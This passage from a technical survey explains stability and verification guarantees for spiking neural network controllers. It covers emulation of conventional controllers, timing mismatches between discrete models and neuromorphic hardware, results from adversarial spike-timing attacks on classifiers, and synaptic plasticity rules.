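The two-neuron proof in the previous section works only for a plant with one state variable. For larger linear plants, Petri and colleagues use emulation, in which the engineer designs a conventional controller that stabilizes the plant, then builds a spiking network that imitates the controller's command. The proof doesn't have to follow individual spikes because it shows that the imitation is close and that the loop tolerates the remaining error.

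### A distance suited to spikes

In the model, a spike is an infinitely high, infinitely short impulse with a fixed area α, so the usual ways of comparing two signals don't work. Suppose the conventional command is constantly 1 and the spiking network sends an impulse of area 0.1 every 0.1 units of time. The difference between the two is infinite at each spike, and the total absolute difference keeps growing by 2 per unit of time. But the running totals of the two commands never differ by more than 0.1.

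Petri and colleagues therefore measure a signal v by the largest value its running total ever reaches:

‖v‖⋆ = sup over t ≥ 0 of |∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds|

An integrate-and-fire neuron without a leak stays close to its target in this distance. Let y be the measurement and Δ the neuron's threshold, and suppose the neuron accumulates y while y is positive. Each spike uses up Δ of accumulated input and delivers an impulse of area α. If the engineer sets α/Δ = K, the only difference between the running totals of K·max(0, y) and of the spikes comes from the potential p still stored in the neuron:

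∫₀ᵗ (K·max(0, y) − spikes) ds = K(p(t) − p(0))

The potential is always between 0 and Δ, so this difference is at most α in size. A second neuron does the same for negative y. Together they approximate the command Ky with an error of at most α₁ + α₂, or max(α₁, α₂) if both potentials start at zero. This holds for any measurement signal that stays bounded over finite times. Shrinking the spikes and the threshold in proportion makes the error as small as desired.

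### Why the loop tolerates the error

The plant is x′ = Ax + Bu with measurement y = Cx, where x lists the plant's state variables and A, B and C are matrices. The theorem assumes that some fixed matrix K makes the conventional loop

x̄′ = Āx̄, with Ā = A + BKC

stable. Let x̃ = x − x̄ be the gap between the spiking loop and the conventional one from the same starting state, and let e = Ky − u be the error in the command. Then

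x̃′ = Āx̃ − Be

The error e contains impulses, but its running total E does not, and E is small. Adding BE to the gap removes the impulses. If z = x̃ + BE, then

z′ = Āz − ĀBE

which is a stable system with a small, bounded input. The invariant w in the previous section removed the jumps in the same way. Since x̃ = z − BE, the gap satisfies, at every time t,

|x̃(t)| ≤ γ(α₁ + α₂), with γ = ‖B‖ + ∫₀^∞ ‖Āe^(Ās)B‖ ds

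The conventional loop converges to the target, so the spiking loop ends up within γ(α₁ + α₂) of it. The paper reaches the same bound through integration by parts.

The general property behind this argument is that a system's state obeys

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) + γ(‖v‖⋆)

for every spiky input v, where β fades with time and γ(‖v‖⋆) shrinks to zero with ‖v‖⋆. Petri and colleagues call it spiky-input-to-state stability, while other work uses the name integral spiking-input-to-state stability. They prove that a linear system has it exactly when the system is stable in the ordinary sense, so an engineer with a linear plant has nothing further to check.

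This theorem holds from every starting state, unlike the one Petri and colleagues proved for the two-neuron loop. For the loop worked by hand in the previous section, it gives the same final bound of 0.8.

### From a wanted accuracy to neuron parameters

An inverted pendulum near upright follows q″ = q + u, where q is the angle. One unit of time is about 0.32 seconds for a pendulum one metre long. Suppose a sensor reports y = q + q′, the angle plus the angular speed, and the engineer wants the state (angle and speed together) to settle within 0.05 of upright.

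1. The conventional command u = −2y gives q″ = −q − 2q′, which is stable. The minus sign means that each neuron pushes against the tilt it detects.
2. The formula gives γ ≈ 2.57 for this loop.
3. The two spike sizes may therefore add up to at most 0.05/2.57 ≈ 0.0194, so each can be 0.0097.
4. The threshold is the spike size divided by the gain of 2, or 0.00485.

When the pendulum is at rest with a tilt of 0.2, a neuron fires about 41 times per unit of time, or roughly 130 times a second. Close to upright, where y is at most 0.07, the rate falls below 15 per unit of time. The theorem covers any starting state, but a real neuron and motor have a maximum rate, which limits how far from upright the guarantee applies in practice.

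Errors in the neuron parameters change the gain. This loop is stable for any gain above 1, so the ratio of spike size to threshold could drop by almost half without destabilizing it, as long as the ratio drops equally in both neurons. If the two ratios differ, the spikes approximate a controller with one gain for positive measurements and another for negative ones. The loop remains stable if the difference is small, but stability under a large difference needs a separate proof.

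If the sensor measured only the angle, the method would fail at its first step. The controllers in this theorem multiply the current measurement by a constant, so they cannot estimate the speed from earlier angles. A command u = −kq gives q″ = (1 − k)q, and for every k the angle can grow without bound or oscillate forever.

### A reactor controlled by eight neurons

When a plant has several inputs and measurements, the network needs two neurons for each entry of K. Petri and colleagues simulate an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables, two inputs and two measurements, so K has four entries and the network has eight neurons. The state starts about 10.7 from its target, and the simulation covers 10 units of time.

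| Spike sizes and thresholds | Spikes | Guaranteed gap to conventional loop | Largest gap in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 175 | 3.348 | 1.101 |
| divided by 4 | 540 | 0.838 | 0.284 |
| divided by 15 | 1,421 | 0.223 | 0.075 |

The guaranteed bound is about three times the simulated gap in every row. An engineer who relied on it would therefore choose smaller, more frequent spikes than this run needed. Computing the weighted sums of the measurements before they reach the neurons would halve the number of neurons and tighten the bound.

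No actuator can deliver an impulse of zero width. For pulses of finite width, Petri and colleagues prove that each neuron still approximates its target, with an error of up to 2α instead of α, if each pulse ends before the next begins. They have not extended the stability theorem to such pulses. The time between pulses depends on the plant's motion, which depends on the pulse width.

### Adding a leak

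These neurons don't leak, unlike the LIF neurons used in most spiking networks. A neuron with leak rate μ loses some input before it can contribute to a spike, so the gap between the running totals can grow without limit. A constant measurement below μΔ never makes the neuron fire.

For linear plants, a short calculation repairs the argument. Suppose both neurons have the same spike size α and start at zero. The error then has two parts, one whose running total is at most α and one whose size is always at most μα. The first part contributes γα, as before. The second is an ordinary bounded disturbance, so it contributes at most μα ∫₀^∞ ‖e^(Ās)B‖ ds. For the plant x′ = x + u with u = −2x and spikes of size 0.1, a leak rate of μ = 1 raises the final radius from 0.2 to 0.3.

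*On the stability of event-based control with neuronal dynamics* (Eilers, Stapmanns and colleagues, 2026) analyzes several leaky neurons that act on a plant with several inputs, and bounds the time between spikes. In *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication*, Petri, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) say their approach covers a larger class of plants. It does not require the inputs to act directly on every state variable (full actuation) or to enter the equations linearly. The pendulum above is not fully actuated, because its motor changes the speed directly but the angle only through the speed.

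### Disturbances and adapting thresholds

A steady disturbance shifts the point where the loop settles. If x′ = x + u + d with u = −2x and d = 0.5, even the conventional loop settles at 0.5 instead of zero. Petri and colleagues note that the emulation bound still holds with an extra term proportional to the largest disturbance, but smaller spikes do not reduce that term.

A controller can instead estimate the disturbance and cancel it. *Bio-plausible Neuromorphic Disturbance Observer Based on Emulation Theory* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with four neurons for the estimate and two for the feedback command. The plant is linear, and the disturbance can vary over time as long as its rate of change stays below a known limit. Each spike raises a neuron's threshold, up to a maximum, and the threshold decays towards its baseline while the neuron is silent. In simulations with noise,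 these adaptive thresholds reduced the number of spikes to 42.6 percent of the number with fixed thresholds, while the disturbance estimate remained about as accurate.

For the adapting version, the theorem gives no fixed final radius if a neuron keeps firing, because the error bound and the bound on the plant's state both contain a term that grows with the number of spikes. Suppose the gain is 1, every spike has size 0.1, and frequent firing has raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.15. Each spike now uses up 0.15 of accumulated input but delivers only 0.1, so after 100 such spikes the running total is too low by 5. The growing term disappears if the threshold is fixed and matches the spike size.

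Scaling each spike by the amount of input it represents may be a simple way to stop the errors from accumulating. A receiver given the adaptation rule could calculate that amount, because the threshold depends only on its starting value and the times of earlier spikes. The actuator would then have to deliver pulses of different sizes.

The class of plants is also narrow. The command cancels the disturbance by multiplying the estimate by the inverse of B, which exists only if the plant has as many independent inputs as state variables. A plant with one input can therefore have only one state variable, which again excludes the pendulum.

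### Nonlinear plants

Impulses cause a more basic difficulty in nonlinear plants, because the equations may not determine a spike's effect. Suppose x′ = x·u and u is an impulse of area 1. If the impulse is the limit of ever narrower pulses, it multiplies x by about 2.72. If it is a jump that adds x times the area, it doubles x.

Petri, Postoyan, Heemels and Steur (2026) avoid this by using spikes only to send sensor readings to the controller, not to drive the plant. Two neurons per measurement turn the readings into spikes, each of which needs just one bit, for "up" or "down". A filter at the receiving end turns the spikes back into a continuous estimate of the readings, which a conventional controller uses to compute an ordinary command.

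For one measurement, the filter can be

ŷ′ = −aŷ + a·(spikes)

so ŷ jumps by aα at each spike and decays in between. The filter is linear even when the plant is not, so the emulation argument applies to it. If the potentials start at zero, ŷ differs by at most 2aα from what the filter would output if it received y directly. With a = 5 and spikes of size 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A smaller a reduces this error but makes the filter slower to follow the plant, with a lag of about 1/a.

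The remaining condition concerns only the conventional loop, including the filter but without spikes. It must be input-to-state stable, which means that bounded disturbances and measurement errors cause only bounded deviations, and that small ones cause small deviations. Under this condition, the complete loop satisfies

distance from target ≤ max{β, γ(disturbance), γ(noise), γ(spike sizes)}

at all times. As before, β fades with time, and each γ term is small when its argument is small. Measurement noise cannot cause infinitely many spikes in a finite time, and the engineer does not need to know how large the noise is.

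For linear plants, the engineer can always meet the condition if the inputs can influence every unstable motion and the measurements can reveal it. The pendulum with only an angle sensor qualifies, because this controller can have internal states that estimate the speed. For nonlinear plants, the engineer has to prove that the condition holds for each plant. One sufficient test requires the effect of the filter's lag to shrink each time it travels around the loop.

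The example is a single-link robot arm with a flexible joint. It has four state variables, all measured with noise, so the encoder uses eight neurons. Petri and colleagues prove that the condition holds for this arm and then simulate it from 100 starting positions.

| Spike size and threshold | Spikes per unit of time | Average error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,130 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 113 | 0.150 |
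| 1 | 11.7 | 1.472 |
| no spikes, continuous signal | – | 0.131 |

The theorem does not predict these errors, because it shows only that some function γ exists and gives no values for this arm. An engineer therefore cannot calculate the spike size needed for a desired accuracy, as one can in the linear case.

Many of the spikes are avoidable. The neurons encode the joint angles themselves, which are about 4.7 and 4.6 at the target position. With a threshold of 0.1, they send about 93 spikes per unit of time even when the arm is at the target. Subtracting the target angles before the signal reaches the neurons would remove most of these spikes, but would require supplying those angles to the sensor.

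With the smallest spikes, the error was lower than with a continuous signal. Petri and colleagues suggest that noise shifts the times of the spikes without changing their size, so the neurons act as an extra filter. But the proof implies that as the spikes get smaller still, the loop behaves more and more like the continuous one with the same noise, so the error must return towards 0.131. The result at 0.01 might be a real benefit of intermediate spike sizes or an effect of the simulation's time step. Rerunning the simulation with smaller steps would help to decide between them.

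### Fuel pellets and predictive spiking

Fuelling a fusion reactor is one application where fixed-size impulses are realistic, because the fuel arrives as frozen pellets. Jansen, Petri and colleagues applied neuromorphic control to this problem in papers from 2025 and 2026.

Only part of the emulation proof carries over to such a controller. If an integrate-and-fire neuron launches one pellet each time it fires, the single-neuron bound guarantees that the total fuel delivered stays within one pellet of what the corresponding conventional controller would have commanded from the same measurements, as long as the launcher can keep up. The stability theorem does not apply, because it assumes a linear plant and spikes in both directions, while a pellet can only add fuel. The engineer also cannot make the error arbitrarily small when the hardware fixes the pellet size. Simulations can show how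 the reactor's fuel level behaves under these limits, but they do not prove stability.

*Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (Agliati, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) is best read as describing a design method. Petri and colleagues cite it as an example of controller design and for its model of spikes as impulses, but not for stability results.

### Designed and trained controllers

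Emulation avoids the two main limitations of the search-based methods because its guarantees hold for unlimited time and each added neuron adds one term to the error bound instead of multiplying the number of states. For a linear plant, the engineer can also calculate the whole guarantee before building anything.

These guarantees require a network whose structure and ratio of spike size to threshold follow from the conventional controller. Such a network has no behavior to learn, and it performs as well as the controller it copies, up to the stated error. Any advantage would have to come from the hardware, and Petri and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to show improvements in energy use or robustness. None of these theorems covers networks like the two that fly the butterfly-like robot.

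A larger spiking network can emulate more than a constant gain. Petri and colleagues prove that, for one measurement, a single layer of N + 3 neurons can emulate any continuous command curve made of N + 1 straight pieces. A conventional ReLU network with one input computes such a curve, so an engineer could train one and then emulate it with spiking neurons. But the stability proof would also require the trained conventional loop to tolerate spiky errors, and there is no general test for this in nonlinear loops.

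Stacking layers breaks the argument in a different way. Suppose a first layer alternately sends spikes of +0.1 and −0.1. The running total never exceeds 0.1, so this signal is close to zero in the distance ‖·‖⋆. But a neuron in the next layer that accumulates only positive input would reach 10 after 100 pairs of spikes, instead of roughly zero. A small error after one layer can therefore become unbounded after two. Placing a filter between the layers, as in the communication scheme, would turn the spikes back into a signal that is accurate at every moment, and a ReLU does not amplify the error in such a signal. However, each filter would add lag, and the conventional loop would have to remain stable with the combined lag.

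For a trained spiking controller, it may be more practical to check the finished network than to build it from a proof. Suppose a solver shows that the network's command stays within d of the pendulum command −2(q + q′) for every state in a region and every possible membrane potential. If the loop never leaves that region and the time between commands is negligible, the pendulum settles within about 1.35d of upright, or about 0.07 when d = 0.05. The solver has to examine only one command at a time, and the stability argument extends the result to unlimited time. However, this approach can certify a learned controller only if its commands stay within d of those from a controller an engineer could have written down.

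## When spike timing in the device differs from the model

Checking a finished network and then applying a stability theorem works only if the model in the solver spikes like the network on the chip. Solvers and model checkers usually divide time into steps, but real spikes can arrive at any moment.

Suppose a neuron has threshold 1, its potential halves every millisecond (ms), and it receives two spikes of weight 0.6. If they arrive 0.2 ms apart, the potential from the first spike has decayed to 0.52 when the second arrives, so the total reaches 1.12 and the neuron fires. If they arrive 0.8 ms apart, the total reaches only 0.94 and the neuron does not fire. A model with 1 ms steps adds up the spikes within each step and halves the potential between steps. It can get the first case wrong if the spikes fall in different steps, since the total is then 0.9, and the second case wrong if they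 fall in the same step, since the total is then 1.2.

| Spike times | Gap | Real neuron | Model with 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 ms | 0.2 ms | reaches 1.12, fires | two different steps: 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, silent |
| 0.1 and 0.9 ms | 0.8 ms | reaches 0.94, silent | same step: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, fires |

The errors go in both directions, so the engineer cannot treat the model as a conservative approximation. A proof that the neuron stays silent, or that it responds, could fail to hold on the device.

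### Finer steps

The real neuron fires if the gap is at most log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, the model can be wrong only for gaps between 0.5 and 0.6 ms. Steps of 0.01 ms narrow that range to between 0.58 and 0.59 ms, and smaller steps narrow it further but never eliminate it.

Shorter time steps quickly make verification harder. A 10 ms window has 10 steps of 1 ms but 100 steps of 0.1 ms. If 20 inputs each spike at most once, the number of input patterns grows from about 10²¹ to 10⁴⁰. SMT solvers would be unlikely to finish in a practical time, since their run time grew exponentially between five and eight steps in the experiments described earlier.

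There may also be no step length short enough to preserve every possible order of events. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli (1998) studied this question in *On Discretization of Delays in Timed Automata and Digital Circuits*, for circuits in which each gate's delay has whole-number lower and upper limits. If the circuit has no feedback and each input changes at most once, a short enough step preserves every order. Only the order of the fractional parts of the event times matters, and n events have at most n different fractional parts, so a step of 1/(n + 1) is enough. For 99 events and delay limits in whole milliseconds, the step is 0.01 ms.

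With feedback, events can continue forever and the argument fails. Asarin and colleagues give a three-gate circuit with an order of events that no grid can reproduce. Their gates have delays but no membrane potentials, so the result does not apply directly to spiking networks. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a recurrent network has a safe step length. Another scheme, according to *Sampled Semantics of Timed Automata* (2010), keeps every order of events but distorts the passage of time. This scheme would be hard to use for a controller, because the plant moves in real time.

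### When whole-number times are enough

Many properties do not require the model to reproduce every order of events. For these, checking only whole-number times can be enough to cover all real times.

If a timed automaton with whole-number time limits can reach a bad location at all, it can reach it at whole-number times, provided the limits are not strict. Suppose two events must be at least 2 and at most 3 ms apart, and they occur at 0.9 and 3.1 ms. Rounding both times down gives 0 and 3, which still satisfies the limits, and the same works for any other non-strict whole-number limits. If the events had to be more than 2 and less than 3 ms apart, no whole-number times would qualify, and a check using only whole-number times would miss the run. *Unknown Biases and Timing Constraints in Timed Automata* (2024) also requires non-strict limits for automata with probabilities and unknown parameters.

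*A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) states a more general condition, which goes back to work by Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli in 1992. For a given number ε between 0 and 1, times whose fractional part is at most ε are rounded down, and all others are rounded up. A system is closed under digitization if, for every ε, it allows the rounded version of each of its runs. If the system is closed under digitization and the property satisfies a matching condition in the other direction, a proof for whole-number times also holds for real times. Properties that depend only on the sequence of states, such as "output k never fires", always satisfy the matching condition.

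The neuron with continuous decay is not closed under digitization. With ε = 0.95, input spikes at 0.9 and 1.1 ms round to 0 and 1 ms, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 ms to 1 ms. The neuron fires in the original run but would not fire with a 1 ms gap. The rounded run still contains the output spike, so it is impossible.

The timed automaton of De Maria and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies the leak once per accumulation period and compares its clock only with whole numbers. With 1 ms periods, spikes at 0.9 and 1.1 ms fall into different periods. Rounding can move both to exactly 1 ms, when the first period ends. But Ciatto's definitions don't fix the order of events at that instant, so the checker also explores a run that matches the original, with the first period ending between the two spikes.

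Whole-number times are therefore sufficient because the model allows simultaneous events to occur in any order, which also made the diamond network awkward to check. If ten spikes reach a neuron just as its period ends, they can arrive in about 3.6 million orders. Even a checker that recognizes identical states has to consider up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of spikes that arrive before the decision. Fixing the order removes this work, but the proof then holds only for devices that use the same order.

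The input generators must also meet the condition, but Ciatto's generator that spikes strictly inside each time window does not. With 1 ms windows, it could never spike at a whole-number time, so a check limited to whole-number times would examine no input. Uppaal does not have this problem because it uses real-valued clocks.

Whole-number checks can handle fairly large models. Asarin and colleagues showed that an earlier check of a discretized circuit with up to 55 clocks was also valid for real-valued time. However, a gate stores far less information than a neuron with a potential. These results also relate whole-number times to real times only within the same automaton, so they do not show that an automaton that leaks once per period behaves like a neuron whose potential decays continuously.

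### Why an exact model of the decay does not solve the problem

A timed automaton's clocks cannot follow an exponential decay, but with only two spikes, an engineer could leave out the potential and use a clock to measure the gap between them. The neuron would fire if the gap is at most log₂ 1.5, which is irrational. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) explains that an algorithm can always determine which locations an automaton can reach if its guards contain only rational numbers, but that no algorithm can do so for every automaton if the guards can contain both 1 and √2. A model that combines the exact limit on the gap with a refractory period of 3 ms is therefore outside the class for which an algorithm is guaranteed to find the answer.

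Replacing clocks with more flexible variables can also make reachability undecidable, meaning that no algorithm works for every model in the class. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that this happens when a timed automaton gains a single stopwatch, a variable that either advances at rate 1 or stands still. A neuron without a leak can behave like a stopwatch if it charges at a constant rate while an input is on and holds its potential while the input is off. A tool may still settle the question for a particular controller, but it can also run forever.

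Henzinger and colleagues also identify a larger class that remains decidable, called initialized rectangular automata. Each variable may change at any rate within a given interval. For example, a water level may fall by 2 to 4 centimetres per second. The model cannot compare variables that have different intervals, and a variable must receive a new value whenever its interval changes.

A neuron fits into this class only approximately. While its potential is between 0.5 and 0.6, it falls at a rate between 0.34 and 0.42 per ms, so a rectangular automaton can approximate the decay band by band. An arriving spike is harder to represent. The automaton can only leave a variable unchanged or choose its new value from a fixed interval, so it cannot add 0.6 to the current potential. Instead, a potential between 0.5 and 0.6 jumps to any value between 1.1 and 1.2. This is sound, but it discards the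 exact potential at every spike. Narrower bands reduce this loss of precision but require more locations.

### What different chips guarantee

How far a discrete-time proof applies depends on how the hardware keeps time.

| Hardware | Possible differences from the model | What the proof must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Digital cores that synchronize at every step | real duration of a step; the step in which an outside event arrives | the same arithmetic, spike delays and order of operations as the chip |
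| Event-driven digital processors | late, reordered or lost spikes | a longest delay, and either no losses or a model that includes them |
| Analog circuits | thresholds, decay rates and exact spike times | a range for every parameter, and real-valued time |

Intel's Loihi chips belong in the first row because their cores start a new step only after every core has finished the previous one and delivered its spikes. In *A Theory of Timed Automata*, Alur and Dill consider discrete time appropriate for similar synchronous circuits, in which signals change exactly when a clock signal arrives. For such a chip, the 1 ms model in the opening example can be correct, because the chip itself adds up the spikes within each step. The model's answers are wrong only as a description of a neuron with continuous decay.

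Outside the chip, time is still continuous. A sensor event near the end of a step may be registered in that step or the next, so the model should allow both. The real duration of a step can also vary with spike traffic. This does not affect a proof about the network alone, but a closed-loop proof needs an upper bound on the duration because the plant keeps moving during the step.

SpiNNaker, an event-driven machine from the University of Manchester, has many small processors that run on their own timers and send spikes as messages. If the network between them is congested, messages can arrive late, and routers can discard those they cannot forward in time.

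Even a small delay can invalidate a proof. The earlier neuron with weight 0.5, leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1 provably never fires if it receives at most one spike per step. But if the first spike arrives one step late, together with the second, the potential reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the neuron fires.

If no spike is more than D steps late, the worst case is that the last D + 1 spikes arrive together and each earlier one arrives D steps late. The neuron is then certain never to fire if

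w(D + 1/(1 − λ)) ≤ θ

With D = 0 this is the bound derived earlier, which allows a weight of 0.5. With D = 1 it allows only 1/3.

Losing spikes does not affect this bound because all the weights are positive, but it can if some weights are negative (inhibitory). Suppose two spikes of weight 0.6 and one of weight −0.3 reach a neuron with threshold 1 in the same step. The potential is 0.9, so the neuron stays silent. If the inhibitory spike is lost, the potential is 1.2 and the neuron fires.

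In analog neuromorphic chips, such as Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS, circuits implement the neuron's equations in continuous time. Small manufacturing differences give nominally identical neurons different thresholds and decay rates. In the opening example with a gap of 0.2 ms, the neuron still fires if only its threshold changes, from 1 to 1.1, or if only its decay changes, so that its potential halves every 0.7 ms instead of every 1 ms. With both changes, the potential reaches only 1.09 and the neuron stays silent, a failure that testing one parameter at a time would miss.

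Suppose the threshold can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and the half-life anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 ms. The neuron is certain to fire only if the gap is at most 0.21 ms, and certain to stay silent only if it exceeds 1.2 ms. For gaps between these values, neurons on the same chip can respond differently. A discrete-time proof that uses the nominal values does not apply to such a chip. Measuring each neuron narrows the ranges, but the proof then applies only to that chip, and only while its parameters stay within the measured ranges.

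### How much timing matters in trained networks

Recent evidence shows that trained networks can be very sensitive to timing errors, at least to badly chosen shifts in spike times.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, attacked networks that classify recordings from event cameras, which send a spike whenever the brightness of a pixel changes. The inputs had ten time steps, and the attacks moved spikes in time without adding or removing any. When the input recorded only whether a pixel had spiked in each step, moving each spike by at most one step changed 92 to 100 percent of the correct decisions, across three data sets and several networks. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so no sound method could prove those decisions robust to shifts of one step.

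Moving only a few spikes was also effective if they could move any distance. The table gives the results for recordings of hand gestures.

| Spikes moved | Share of all spikes | Correct decisions changed, in three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 28 to 56% |
| 2,000 | 1.2% | 68 to 91% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 98 to 99% |

The paper's abstract reports over 90 percent success with fewer than 2 percent of the spikes. This table supports that figure for only one of the three networks.

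Yu and colleagues argue that such shifts are realistic because event cameras have timing noise and delays, but this seems too strong for shifts of a whole step. Recordings in N-MNIST, one of their data sets, last about 0.3 seconds, so one of ten equal steps is roughly 30 ms. If the spikes are spread evenly, a timing error of up to 1 ms could move only about 7 percent of them into a neighbouring step. The attacker also knew all the weights and chose the most harmful shifts, whereas ordinary noise is not chosen to cause errors. The results are strong evidence against worst-case guarantees, but they do not show how often a camera's own noise would cause an error.

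Existing proofs cover much smaller timing shifts than those at which attacks work. Seong and colleagues proved that decisions about handwritten digits were robust when the input spikes moved by one or two time steps in total. On N-MNIST, which also contains handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues changed 26 to 69 percent of decisions with a total shift of 500 steps and at least 95 percent with 1,000. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but neither study covers total shifts between two and 500 steps.

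Recording the number of spikes in each step, instead of only their presence, helped in some cases. For one gesture network, it reduced the success rate of attacks that shift spikes by one step from 96.4 to 65.9 percent. Training on retimed inputs was much less useful. With presence-only inputs, the same network classified 95 percent of unmodified recordings correctly before this training and 23 to 48 percent afterward, depending on which of three versions of the training was used. Under one-step attacks, the retrained network was correct less than 10 percent of the time.

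The speech classifier described earlier was far less fragile, with 13 of 84 recordings vulnerable, but Dikmen's single-count moves were a much milder test. One of the 13 had only one harmful move among 6,941. Trying 100 random moves on each recording would find, on average, between seven and eight of the 13. Dikmen notes that these moves do not model physical jitter.

Dikmen also tested two smaller networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Their accuracies were 72.3 and 72.5 percent, yet one had about five times as many label-changing moves as the other. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two controllers are similarly sensitive to timing, and an engineer who retrains a network should repeat the timing check.

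### Intervals for times and parameters

The most direct remedy is to let the model do everything that the device might do. For the neuron in the opening example, the engineer can use two rules that overlap:

- If the gap is at most 0.6 ms, the neuron may fire.
- If the gap is at least 0.5 ms, the neuron may stay silent.

The model allows both outcomes for gaps between 0.5 and 0.6 ms, so it includes every response of the real neuron. Both limits are multiples of 0.1 ms, and both are inclusive. If the rest of the model also meets these conditions, a check in steps of 0.1 ms covers continuous time and continuous decay. However, the checker may raise false alarms by reporting a failure that depends on the wrong outcome for a gap of 0.55 ms. The two rules also work only for two spikes. With more spikes, the response depends on several gaps, so the engineer has to use ranges of potentials instead.

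Delays can also be specified as intervals. In the circuits of Asarin and colleagues, a gate ignores any input change that lasts less than its minimum delay and must respond to one that lasts at least its maximum delay. For durations in between, the gate may do either. Each gate needs its own clock, so a model of k gates has k clocks and 2ᵏ combinations of outputs.

When processors have separate timers, a rectangular automaton can represent each timer as a clock that runs up to 1 percent fast or slow. Henzinger and colleagues translate an automaton with n of these drifting clocks into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 ordinary clocks. One hundred drifting timers therefore become 201 ordinary clocks, and storing each zone takes a table of 202 × 202 entries.

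Engineers would often prefer to find the largest delay that keeps the controller safe. According to *An undecidable problem for timed automata*, finding suitable parameter values is undecidable even when only one parameter is unknown. Checking one proposed interval at a time avoids this problem but may not find the exact limit.

### Margins around the threshold

Another option is to prove that the potential never comes close to the threshold without clearly crossing it. Small timing errors then cannot change whether the neuron fires.

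Suppose a neuron has only excitatory inputs, its potential halves every millisecond, and each input spike can arrive up to ε ms early or late. Its first output spike moves by at most ε ms if, in the model,

- the potential stays below θ/2^(2ε) until the neuron fires, and
- the potential is at least θ·2^(2ε) when it fires.

Shifting the spikes changes the time between any input and the decision by at most 2ε, so each spike's contribution changes by a factor of at most 2^(2ε). By ε ms after the predicted firing time, every input the neuron needs has arrived. For ε = 0.04, the factor is 1.057. Both pairs in the opening example have enough margin, because 1.12 is above 1.057 and 0.94 is below 1/1.057 ≈ 0.946. If the neuron never fires in the model, the first condition alone guarantees that it does not fire in the device.

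In a feedforward network where every neuron fires at most once, the error does not grow from layer to layer as long as each neuron has this margin. But if every connection adds its own timing error of up to 0.01 ms, ten layers can add as much as 0.1 ms, so the later layers need wider margins.

This rule does not hold for neurons with inhibitory inputs. Suppose two spikes of weight 0.6 and one of weight −0.5 arrive together at a neuron with threshold 1. The potential reaches only 0.7, well below the threshold, but if the inhibitory spike is even slightly late, the potential reaches 1.2 first and the neuron fires. The engineer must therefore prove that the inhibitory spike arrives early enough, or check both orders. The engineer must take the same care with later output spikes, because an input that arrives close to a reset can count either before or after it.

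Trained controllers usually have inhibitory weights and many potentials close to the threshold, so few are likely to pass such a test without special training. A large output margin cannot replace the test. When Dikmen's 84 correct recordings are ordered from smallest output margin to largest, the recording with only one harmful move ranks 44th.

### Making the device match the model

Synchronous execution removes timing differences inside the network, so the engineer can keep a simple discrete-time model. But every core must wait for the slowest one, and an event that just misses a step must wait for the next. This delay can destabilize a control loop, as in the earlier example of a command arriving one step late.

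The engineer can also include the hardware in the proof. *Sampled Semantics of Timed Automata* describes two ways to do this. One changes the meaning of the timed automaton to allow for small reaction delays, so that any platform that is fast enough can implement it. The other models the platform as timed automata and checks the controller on that platform. The second approach suits a chip with known message delays, but the platform's clocks and states add to a model that is probably already too large.

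An easier check is to send the same spikes to the device and the model and compare every output spike, including its time. Comparing only counts or decisions is not enough, since Pedersen and colleagues found simulators that agreed on the number of spikes but not on their timing. If 3,000 independent random tests all match, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs drawn in the same way would produce a mismatch. The link between device and model is then statistical, as in statistical model checking, even if the proof about the model is exact.

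The tests should use the final program under its real operating conditions. Dikmen ran 25,820 label-changing moves on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, and the labels differed for 26 of them. Even adding empty time steps to make the recordings in a batch equal in length changed the labels of 344 out of 9,981 recordings, a much larger share.

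## Verifying a controller whose synapses keep changing

Some spiking controllers keep learning while they run, through plasticity, in which the network's own activity changes its synaptic weights. A device that matches its model exactly when checked can therefore differ from it a week later. The proofs in the earlier sections treat every weight as a constant, so they cover such a controller only until its first weight update.

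### How synapses learn

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes a weight according to the order in which two neurons fire. Let Δt be the time from a spike of the sending neuron to a spike of the receiving neuron. The usual rule is

Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A synapse grows stronger if its spikes tend to arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they tend to arrive just after. A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes in each direction, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ determine how quickly the effect fades as the time between the two spikes grows.

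Papers define STDP differently, in ways that matter for an encoding. *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) defines Δt as above and gives no rule for Δt = 0. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022), a survey, gives Δt the opposite sign and treats simultaneous spikes as weakening the synapse. Simultaneous spikes are common in a discrete-time model, so the engineer has to choose a rule for them. The survey also describes how a circuit can apply STDP without storing spike times. Each neuron keeps a trace, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. When the receiving neuron fires, the weight rises in proportion to the sending neuron's trace.

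In reward-modulated rules, the synapse does not change immediately. It keeps a decaying record of recent spike pairings, called an eligibility trace e, and changes when a reward R arrives:

Δw = η·R·e

where η is the learning rate. *Cortical Spiking Network Interfaced with Virtual Musculoskeletal Arm and Robotic Arm* describes models that learned to reach for a target through reinforcement of this kind.

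Error-driven rules use a measured error E instead of a reward. For a synapse whose sending neuron has recent activity a, the change is

Δw = κ·a·E

where κ is again a learning rate. *Nengo and low-power AI hardware for robust, embedded neurorobotics* (2020) uses a rule of this form, Prescribed Error Sensitivity, for a robot arm, with the command of a conventional controller as the error.

### Two small updates

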